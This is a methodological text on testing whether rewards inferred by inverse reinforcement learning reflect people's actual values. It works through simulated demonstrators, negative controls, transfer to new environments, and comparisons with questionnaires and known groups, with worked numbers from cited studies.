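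An even more informative test would correlate one participant's reward from the standard method with another participant's reward from the new one. If the result were also about 0.75, the rewards would describe the task rather than the person. The fits needed for this test already exist.

Kim and colleagues chose the training length of the component that selects the planner for each situation partly to maximise agreement across training seeds. The reward was already frozen by then, so this choice cannot have raised the 0.75 or the 0.86.

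The length of training did affect the findings about foresight. At the chosen length of 500 steps, pedestrians whose planning depth varied more were less anxious, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.03). The correlation was −0.13 at 250 steps, and −0.08 when training stopped at the point of best prediction on held-back data. Agreement on the measure linked to anxiety rose only from 0.68 at 250 steps to 0.71 at 500. Kim and colleagues report the results for all these lengths.

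### Simulated drivers with known values

The analyst can also keep the estimator and change the demonstrators. Nobody knows what real drivers value, so the analyst simulates drivers, writing two reward functions and picking two biases, such as planning only five seconds ahead and underestimating closing speed. Chan and colleagues' method, which alters one part of the Bellman equation at a time, can generate more biases. The simulated drivers then produce recordings as long as the real ones, on the same roads, and the analyst infers rewards from them with the same estimator.

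This gives four kinds of pair, since two drivers can have the same or different values and the same or different biases. The table shows the expected results for two estimators. The first has the variances of the five-part model, with 0.2 for shared and personal values combined, 0.3 for biases, 0.4 for the artefact and 0.1 for noise. The second tracks values and adds only the noise.

| Pair of simulated drivers | Five-part estimator | Estimator that tracks values |
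|---|---|---|
| Same values, same biases | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Same values, different biases | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Different values, same biases | 0.7 | 0 |
| Different values, different biases | 0.4 | 0 |

With the five-part estimator, measured agreement is higher between drivers who share only their biases than between drivers who share only their values. The 0.4 in its bottom row is the artefact, which any two drivers would have in common. The better estimator gives lower agreement in the top row, 0.67 against 0.9, so a developer who picked the estimator with the highest agreement between similar people would pick the worse one.

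If the simulated drivers follow the rationality model that the estimator assumes, they will have no biases relative to that model, and the results will make the estimator look better than it is. The two reward functions also need to produce different driving. With a pair like Ann and Ben, who behave identically for different reasons, every estimator would fail, and the failure would reflect the environment more than the estimator.

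### Demonstrators who share nothing

A negative control runs the estimator on demonstrators known to have no values in common. The simplest version uses two demonstrators who pick every action with equal probability. An estimator that tracks values should return weights near zero for both, with high uncertainty, and the two sets of weights should not correlate. If they do correlate, the agreement comes from the prior or from something else in the estimator. The analyst should also report the size of the weights, because correlation doesn't depend on size and two sets of tiny weights can be strongly correlated.

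Fixed habits are a harder test. The analyst can take a real driver's overall mix of actions, such as carrying on 78% of the time and accelerating 9%, and simulate a driver who picks actions at random in those proportions, regardless of the traffic. An estimator that tracks values should infer that the simulated driver does not care about the traffic. If the rewards inferred for two simulated drivers agree as much as those for two real drivers, the real drivers' agreement could come entirely from how often they use each action. But if two people always take the same exit, one from preference and one from routine, they leave the same record, and any estimator will give them the same reward.

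In the reversed-rewards test, the analyst gives one simulated driver the negative of the other's reward function. The estimator that tracks values would return rewards that correlate at −0.67. If the two drivers had the same biases, the five-part estimator would return (−0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.5, which would indicate moderate agreement between drivers who want exactly opposite things. An estimator that forbids negative weights, like the one in the side-by-side navigation study, is bound to do badly on this test. Reversing one weight at a time is usually better, because a driver whose whole reward is reversed may try to crash, which would make the recording very short.

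Negative controls estimate the chance of agreement without shared values, which the earlier likelihood-ratio example set at 70% and then at 10%. Even if no control pair agrees strongly, the analyst needs 29 independent pairs to be 95% confident that this chance is below 10%.

Kim and colleagues ran habit controls on their measures of foresight, but not on their rewards. They simulated pedestrians who kept a real participant's overall mix of planning depths but drew from it in the same way in every situation. The true variability of depth between situations was therefore zero, but the fitting procedure returned a median of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for simulated pedestrians whose depth did vary. It also returned a correlation with anxiety of −0.24, close to the −0.30 in the real data. They acknowledge that the overall mix of depths could explain the result without any change between situations.

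The same kind of control, which undermined the previous finding, supported one on the highway task. In the real data, more impulsive drivers increased their planning depth more when they were close to the car ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task score. In the control simulations, the correlation was between −0.19 and 0.11. Running this control on the rewards would require refitting the whole model to simulated people.

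### Rewards that fit every demonstrator

Another approach looks for rewards that several imperfect demonstrators could all have been pursuing. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a separate team from the one behind the foresight study, assume that the analyst knows roughly how skilled each demonstrator is. For demonstrator k, a reward r is feasible if

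(best total achievable under r) − (total that k achieved under r) ≤ ε_k

where ε_k is the most that demonstrator k could have fallen short. To fix the scale, rewards cannot be negative and must sum to 1 over all states and actions. The method finds the feasible set for each demonstrator and keeps only the rewards that lie in every set, which is their intersection.

This works well when people want the same thing but have different limitations. In one experiment, simulated travellers crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one of them. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one traveller and 0.043 with all 20. A maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled data reduced it only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the travellers' common detours as preferences. Every traveller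 had the same destination, so the experiment covers only demonstrators with the same values and different limitations.

The method assumes that there is one common reward. An empty intersection would show that this is false, but in the basic version the intersection is never empty. Suppose Gita always commutes by the coast road because she cannot stand the motorway, and Hal always takes the motorway because he cannot stand the coast road. There is also a back road that neither uses, and each commuter's ε is 0.1. A reward of 0.5 for the coast road, 0.5 for the motorway and 0 for the back road makes both commuters optimal. A proof in the paper uses the general form of this reward, which gives the same positive value to everything that any demonstrator did and zero to everything else. A constant reward also always fits.

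The method then chooses the reward in the intersection that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline, such as someone who picks roads at random. For Gita and Hal, this reward gives the coast road and the motorway between 0.45 and 0.55 each, which matches neither person's preferences.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the intersection, and a smaller intersection can look like progress. Suppose we add Ines, who always takes the back road and also has an ε of 0.1. The rewards for all three roads must now be within 0.1 of one another, whereas the best and worst could previously differ by as much as 0.55. The surviving rewards are close to constant, as if no one cared which road they took. Analysts should therefore report the largest difference between options that the surviving rewards allow, because rewards that become nearly constant are a sign that the demonstrators may want different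 things.

Extra information can make the intersection empty. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show how to add comparisons, in which one demonstrator is known to outperform another by some margin. Suppose the analyst learns that Gita's route beats Hal's by at least 0.2. Under Hal's bound, his route is at most 0.1 worse than the best, so no reward satisfies both. Either Gita and Hal do not share a reward, or the comparison or Hal's bound is wrong.

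An analyst could easily explain this result away by raising Hal's ε to 0.2, which would make a common reward possible again. The paper suggests treating unknown bounds as settings to tune. But an empty intersection counts as evidence only if the analyst fixes the bounds beforehand from something other than the behaviour, such as how well Hal knows the area. The smallest bound that permits a common reward is also worth reporting, because if it would make Hal a far worse commuter than anyone believes, different values are the better explanation.

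### What these tests cannot settle

A grid covers only the assumptions someone thought to vary. Changing the feature set cannot recover information that was never recorded, such as the blood pressure readings missing from the hospital data. Simulated drivers are limited in the same way, because they have only the biases the analyst gave them. Passing all the tests rules out the listed explanations but leaves any others about as likely, compared with shared values, as they were before.

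Disagreement between two estimators shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Adding a third and taking the majority view can make things worse. Suppose two estimators both attribute the effects of short planning to a preference for speed, with the variances from the Monday and Friday example, so their weights correlate at 0.8. A third lacks this distortion but has the same variances from values and noise. Its weights correlate with those of each of the others at 0.2 / √(1.0 × 0.4) = 0.32, so it appears to be the outlier, although its weights correlate with the drivers' actual values at 0.71, compared with 0.45 for each of the other two.

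Predictive accuracy is not a reliable way to choose between methods of inferring rewards, because a model can predict behaviour well without any reward. Kim and colleagues also trained a network only to copy each participant's actions. It predicted 68.9% of the pedestrians' held-out actions and 79.4% of the drivers', more than either of the methods that inferred a reward.

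## Tests that change the environment or bring in outside evidence

The copying network in Kim and colleagues' study had an easy prediction task because it was tested on the same task it learned from. Someone who overtakes seven times out of ten on a given road will probably do so again tomorrow, whatever their reasons. The reasons matter when the road changes, because an analyst can combine a reward function with the new dynamics to calculate a new policy, whereas a copied policy only describes behavior on the old road.

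### Fixing the prediction first

In a transfer test, the analyst infers a reward in one setting and uses it to predict behaviour in another, recording the predictions before anyone acts there. The analyst keeps the β, planning horizon and normalisation from the original fit, because adjusting them afterwards can make almost any reward fit the new behaviour. For comparison, the analyst also makes predictions from a policy that copies behaviour in the first setting. Once people have had enough practice to learn the new setting, the analyst checks which predictions gave their choices the higher probability.

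Most IRL research has not aimed at this. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that earlier work mostly tried to mimic good behaviour in the observed environments, even when there were several.

A new setting is a useful test only if the competing explanations predict different choices there. If the inferred reward predicts that a driver will overtake 70% of the time on a new road and the copied policy predicts 50%, about 35 choices should favour the more accurate prediction by 20 to 1. If the predictions are 52% and 50%, it would take about 3,700 choices. Two changes that made the predictions differ were moving the deadline, which separated Erin from Carla and Dan, and removing the risk from the tasks, as Oprea did.

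In the first-aid course example, a transfer test shows that the agreement between Ann's and Ben's inferred rewards is false, but also that IRL can predict worse than copying the policy. If the course stopped leading to a certificate, Ann would still take it 80% of the time and Ben 4%. The inferred reward predicts nearly 100% for both, while the copied policy predicts 80%, which is closer for each of them. If both had continued at 80%, the case for shared values would have been much stronger, but the inferred reward would still have been wrong.

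### Which ambiguities more environments remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the freedom to double every weight, is superficial, and nobody needs an experiment to remove it. Experimental ambiguity comes from watching the demonstrator in too few environments. A learner who may design the environments can remove it, to an accuracy of ε, after watching in only

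O(log(d/ε))

of them, where d is the number of values that the reward has to specify. With ε = 0.01, going from 100 values to 10,000 raises the logarithm from 9.2 to 13.8, so a reward a hundred times as large needs only about half as many environments again. The paper also treats a learner who must choose from a limited list and can get only a few demonstrations. That learner picks whichever environment most reduces the volume of rewards still possible, and in a simple maze it did much better than methods that used one environment.

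The number of choices needed to tell Ann and Ben apart depends heavily on the environment. Suppose the analyst leaves their course in place but awards the certificate on only half the evenings they attend. Under their true rewards, Ann would still attend 80% of the time and Ben 71%, so it would take well over a hundred of their choices to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1. With no certificate at all, it would take two or three.

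Some ambiguities remain however many environments are tested. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment, so no transfer test can distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite. Transfer tests also cannot reveal the reward for a feature that never varies across the environments, or for a situation the demonstrator cannot reach in any of them. If people hold the same false belief in every environment, it can affect the inferred reward in all of them.

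### Choosing where to watch

Most of the expense of a demonstration is usually people's time. A laboratory can change the friction of an object, or the road conditions in a simulator, much more cheaply than it can bring a skilled operator back for another session. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which environments, from a fixed list, an analyst should choose for watching a demonstrator. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the demonstrator follows a version of Boltzmann choice with a known β.

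Their method depends on how much each environment reveals about each part of the reward. For a single choice between two options that differ by x on one feature, the information about that feature's weight is

β p(1 − p) x²

where p is the probability that the demonstrator takes the first option. With β = 1 and x = 1, an even choice carries 0.25 and a choice the demonstrator makes 99% of the time carries 0.0099, about 25 times less. If the options don't differ on the feature, the choice carries nothing. For behaviour over many steps, the counterpart is the curvature of the optimal value as the weights change. It is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in unreachable situations, so no amount of watching in that environment will reveal them.

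The analyst first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. In each later round, the analyst picks the environment that adds the most information relative to what the recordings have already provided. Suppose the recordings have accumulated 10 units of information about speed and 0.5 about smoothness. A motorway would add 2 units about speed, and a winding road 0.3 about smoothness. The motorway adds more units, but it increases the information about speed by only a fifth, while the winding road increases the information about smoothness by three fifths. The analyst therefore picks the winding road, refits the reward and repeats the calculation.

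Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst shortfall across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The shortfall is how much worse a policy built from the inferred reward does than the best policy, judged by the true reward. The rate depends on how many parts of the reward the list can reveal, and adding redundant environments does not slow it. For an environment outside the list, the shortfall has a second term, which comes from the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More recordings do not reduce this term. For example, if none of the roads has ice on it, more recordings will not show the analyst how a driver treats ice.

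They tested the method on small random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. After 100 recordings, they measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. In the first set of training environments, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair. In the second, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
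|---|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling through all ten environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL from one environment did worse than copying on both sets, as it did for Ann and Ben. Inferring a reward gave an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Another copying method, which learns a single policy from varied environments, scored 4.91 on the first set and 24.47 on the second. A fair test should therefore give the copying baseline the same demonstrations as the reward-inference method.

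The active method also did better without its first phase, so the theory is more conservative than these problems required. In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, the active method without its first phase needed 20 recordings to match cycling's result with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

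All of these demonstrators were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the method assumed.

### Demonstrators who are slightly wrong

An appendix to the same work relaxes that assumption by letting the demonstrator follow a reward slightly different from the true one, perhaps because they misunderstand the task a little. The guarantee then holds with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator's own behaviour falls short of the best, so the inferred reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator does. Villin and colleagues add, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

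A wrong β, for example, only rescales the reward, but the scale matters here because the shortfall also counts how random the resulting policy is. The bound on the error grows with the square of the relative mistake in β. That square is 0.01 if the demonstrator's true β is 10% above the assumed one, and 0.25 if it is 50% above.

The appendix requires one nearby reward to explain the demonstrator in every environment. If two people share a mistake that meets this condition, their inferred rewards will agree and predict well in every environment, and both will be wrong by the same amount. Other biases do not meet this condition. Carla and Dan seemed not to care about their task with nine days to do it and seemed to care with one, so no single reward fits their behavior in both cases under the assumption of optimal planning. An analyst can look for such biases by fitting each environment separately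 and comparing the results for the same person. If one person's rewards conflict across environments by more than noise can explain, something in the estimator is wrong, even if every pair of people agrees within each environment.

### How much behaviour can rule out

A failed prediction may not mean that the inferred reward was wrong, since behaviour in a new setting also depends on what the demonstrator believes about that setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse of the usual problem of inferring rewards. They assume that the observer can measure what an AI system is trying to maximise, that the system maximises this competently, and that it correctly understands the effects of its actions in the observed environment. The observer does not know the rest of the system's model of the world.

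In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how often each one works. Now every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had before. Within that 40%, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for half, an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 over the whole population. The AI system has never seen the other 60% at this blood pressure, and it could believe anything about them, from treatment 1 always being better to treatment 0 always being better. So its estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 lies somewhere between

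0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.6, and the AI system would certainly avoid treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, two models of the world fit all the observed behaviour but lead to different choices.

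Observing the system in several environments tightens the bounds. Telling the system that something has changed, without saying how, removes them. The bounds also loosen if the system has learned to pursue something only correlated with what the observer measures. In the example, if at least 90% of the patients who recover by the observer's measure also recover by the system's measure, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relationship between the two measures is unknown, the limit falls to −1, and the observer can infer nothing about the system's choice from its behaviour.

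These bounds assume an agent that always picks what it believes is best, which people don't always do. An analyst can still use the approach before running a transfer test, by listing the rewards and beliefs that fit the original recordings and computing what each predicts in the new setting. If the predictions range from never overtaking to always overtaking, no result can rule out the whole list, though it may rule out some of it. But if every prediction puts the overtaking rate between 60% and 70%, a driver who overtakes 20% of the time refutes them all.

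### Training a fresh agent

Another kind of transfer keeps the environment and changes the learner. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examined a version of reward learning in which an agent trains on the reward model while the reward model learns from comparisons of that agent's behaviour. Success is usually judged by whether this agent ends up behaving well. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They used simulated comparisons from a known reward, so they could score both agents against that reward.

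In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more training between comparisons improved its own performance but made the new agents worse. With one million steps of training, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good running, but with eight million they came almost entirely from good running. The reward model therefore probably learned too little about bad running to guide an agent that was just starting to learn.

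A second task had two rooms and a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went into the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward there, and some reward models gave high scores to squares in that room by accident. Many new agents went to those squares and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models lowered these accidental high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The tasks are small and have simple rewards, and the effect of extra training did not appear in the small grid environments. McKinney and colleagues therefore leave open whether the same remedies work at a larger scale.

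Two inferred rewards can agree closely in the situations the recordings cover and differ widely in those a beginner passes through, which is a reason to compute agreement over both. When the demonstrator is a real person, there is no true reward to score the new agent by, but the analyst can show the person the agent's behaviour and ask whether it is what they wanted.

Close agreement between weights does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example in which a user weights path length and smoothness equally, (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates of those weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates have a similarity of 0.98 with the user's weights. On one route, the best path costs the user 5.84, and the paths from the two estimates cost 5.92 and 6.36. On another route, the best path costs 3.39 and the estimates give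 3.56 and 3.39, so the estimate that was worse on the first route is better on the second. In three simulated robot tasks, the average correlation between how well a set of weights performed in one instance and in another was 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80. Testing transfer on a single new route therefore gives only limited evidence about performance on the next.

### Questionnaires and other measures

Evidence from outside the estimator is useful because its errors are likely to differ from the estimator's. For example, a person's self-flattering answers on a questionnaire don't cause an estimator that assumes the wrong discount rate to make the same mistake.

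Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, asked 47 students to drive a simulated car as fast as possible without crashing and to fill in a standard questionnaire about impulsiveness. Students who reported being more impulsive scored lower on the driving task (a correlation of −0.46). Two traditional laboratory tests of impulsiveness had almost no correlation with the questionnaire (0.01 and 0.07). The researchers then used a neural-network method to infer a reward for each student. For more impulsive students, the inferred reward rose faster in the two seconds before they changed lanes to overtake, with a correlation of up to 0.46 with the questionnaire.

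Their main result is that inferred rewards predicted questionnaire scores at 0.72, against 0.48 for simple measures such as task score and speed. The comparison favours the rewards, because the researchers used only those that correlated with the questionnaire across all 47 participants. In one part of the search, they divided situations into 121 cells by speed and distance and found four cells with correlations between 0.35 and 0.39. Chance would produce about two cells that strong. Choosing the rewards on half the participants and predicting the scores of the other half would give a fairer figure.

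The simple measures play the same role here as the copied policy in a transfer test. A good correlation does not always require inferring a reward. In the driving-simulator study *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*, people who reported more traffic violations drove faster through yellow lights, with a correlation of 0.54 for maximum speed.

Even a solid correlation with impulsiveness would not show that the inferred reward captures a value, because Kim and colleagues also linked questionnaires to inferred foresight, which is part of the planner rather than the reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the inferred rewards match what participants experience, and suggest looking at brain activity. *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit* (Lee, Oh and Ahn, 2024), a preliminary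 study, has begun to do so with the same kind of driving task.

An analyst probably needn't worry very much if the inferred rewards and the questionnaire disagree, judging by the best comparison of this kind. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. These included questionnaires about attitudes, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and reports of how often people smoked, gambled and so on. The table shows the average correlations between different measures, and the last column shows the correlation between the two sessions for the 109 people who repeated the measures six months later.

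| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported activities | Same measure after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Reported activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Noise explains little of the weak correlation between questionnaires and tasks. Given their retest correlations of 0.68 and 0.46, the highest correlation we could expect between them is about 0.56, and correcting for this raises the observed 0.06 only to about 0.11. The tasks did not agree with one another either. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also found that tasks were considerably less stable over time than self-reports. Lee and colleagues cite similarly weak links between questionnaires and tasks for self-control.

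If inferred rewards behave like other measures taken from tasks, even a good estimator's rewards might correlate with a questionnaire at only 0.1. An analyst would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, so a null result with 47 people is almost uninformative.

The questionnaires also have their own errors, because people give answers that make them look good, tend to agree with whatever the question says, or stick to the middle or the ends of the scale. Any of these habits could make questionnaires agree with one another, just as a shared estimator can make two inferred rewards agree. Frey and colleagues argue that such errors don't fully explain the agreement. They cite a review of impulsiveness measures in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with what other people said about the person, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. That is good evidence that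 self-reports measure something real, although friends may know the same public image that the person describes on the form.

### Groups that should differ

A known-groups test takes people whose values differ, according to independent evidence, and checks whether the estimator gives them different rewards. It does with real people what a simulation does with artificial drivers who have different reward functions. If the estimator gives the same weight on speed to members of a motor-racing club and to parents who campaign for lower speed limits, then agreement between any other two drivers' inferred rewards is very little evidence that they share values.

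The analyst should state beforehand which weights they expect to differ between the groups and in which direction, then infer all the rewards with the same estimator, without knowing who belongs to which group. It also helps to name a weight that should be the same in both groups, because an estimator that finds differences in every weight is not measuring values.

Groups rarely differ only in their values. Lee and colleagues plan to compare healthy people with patients who have disorders involving impulsiveness, such as attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but these patients may also plan and pay attention differently. In the earlier example, 0.2 of the variance in the inferred speed weight comes from what drivers value and 0.6 from how far ahead they plan. If two groups differ by one standard deviation in how much they value speed, their average inferred weights will differ by 0.45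 standard deviations, and an analyst will need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the groups value speed equally but differ by one standard deviation in how far ahead they plan, their average inferred weights will differ by 0.77 standard deviations, and 26 people per group will be enough. The estimator would therefore pass the test more easily when the groups differ in planning than when they differ in values.

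An analyst can assign values by paying the same drivers for speed in one session and for smoothness in another, in random order. The drivers' habits and eyesight stay the same, so a change in the inferred weights most likely comes from the payment. However, this tests only assigned goals, which people may pursue more deliberately than their own.

### When a prediction succeeds or fails for the wrong reason

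A successful transfer test supports the reward and the planner together, so it can succeed even when the reward is wrong. Drivers who plan only five seconds ahead will also come up fast behind slower cars on a new motorway, which is what an estimator would predict if it had wrongly inferred that they love speed. Similarly, the behaviour of the motorway driver who cared only about smoothness would match the wrong reward on every road where longer gaps make the ride smoother, but not in town. The best new settings are therefore those where the inferred reward and the explanation the analyst suspects predict different behaviour. For example, good long-range warnings of slow traffic should help a driver who plans only a few seconds ahead but make no difference to one who likes speed.

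A failed test is also ambiguous, because values may change with the setting. Frey and colleagues discuss the theory that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, and see it as one reason why tasks agree so poorly. If a driver cares more about speed when other people are racing past, a reward inferred from their driving on an empty road will fail to predict their driving on a busy one, even though the estimator was right about the empty road.

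An analyst can change the dynamics and the cues separately. In a simulator, the analyst can weaken the brakes while the road looks the same, and let people practise until they know how the car responds. If the inferred reward fails to predict their driving after that, the estimator is the most likely cause. The analyst can also keep the car the same and change only things that should not matter to the task, such as the scenery or the wording of the instructions. If behaviour shifts, no single reward over the recorded features will fit both versions, and the analyst has to either add the cue to the feature set or drop the assumption that the person has one reward for both.
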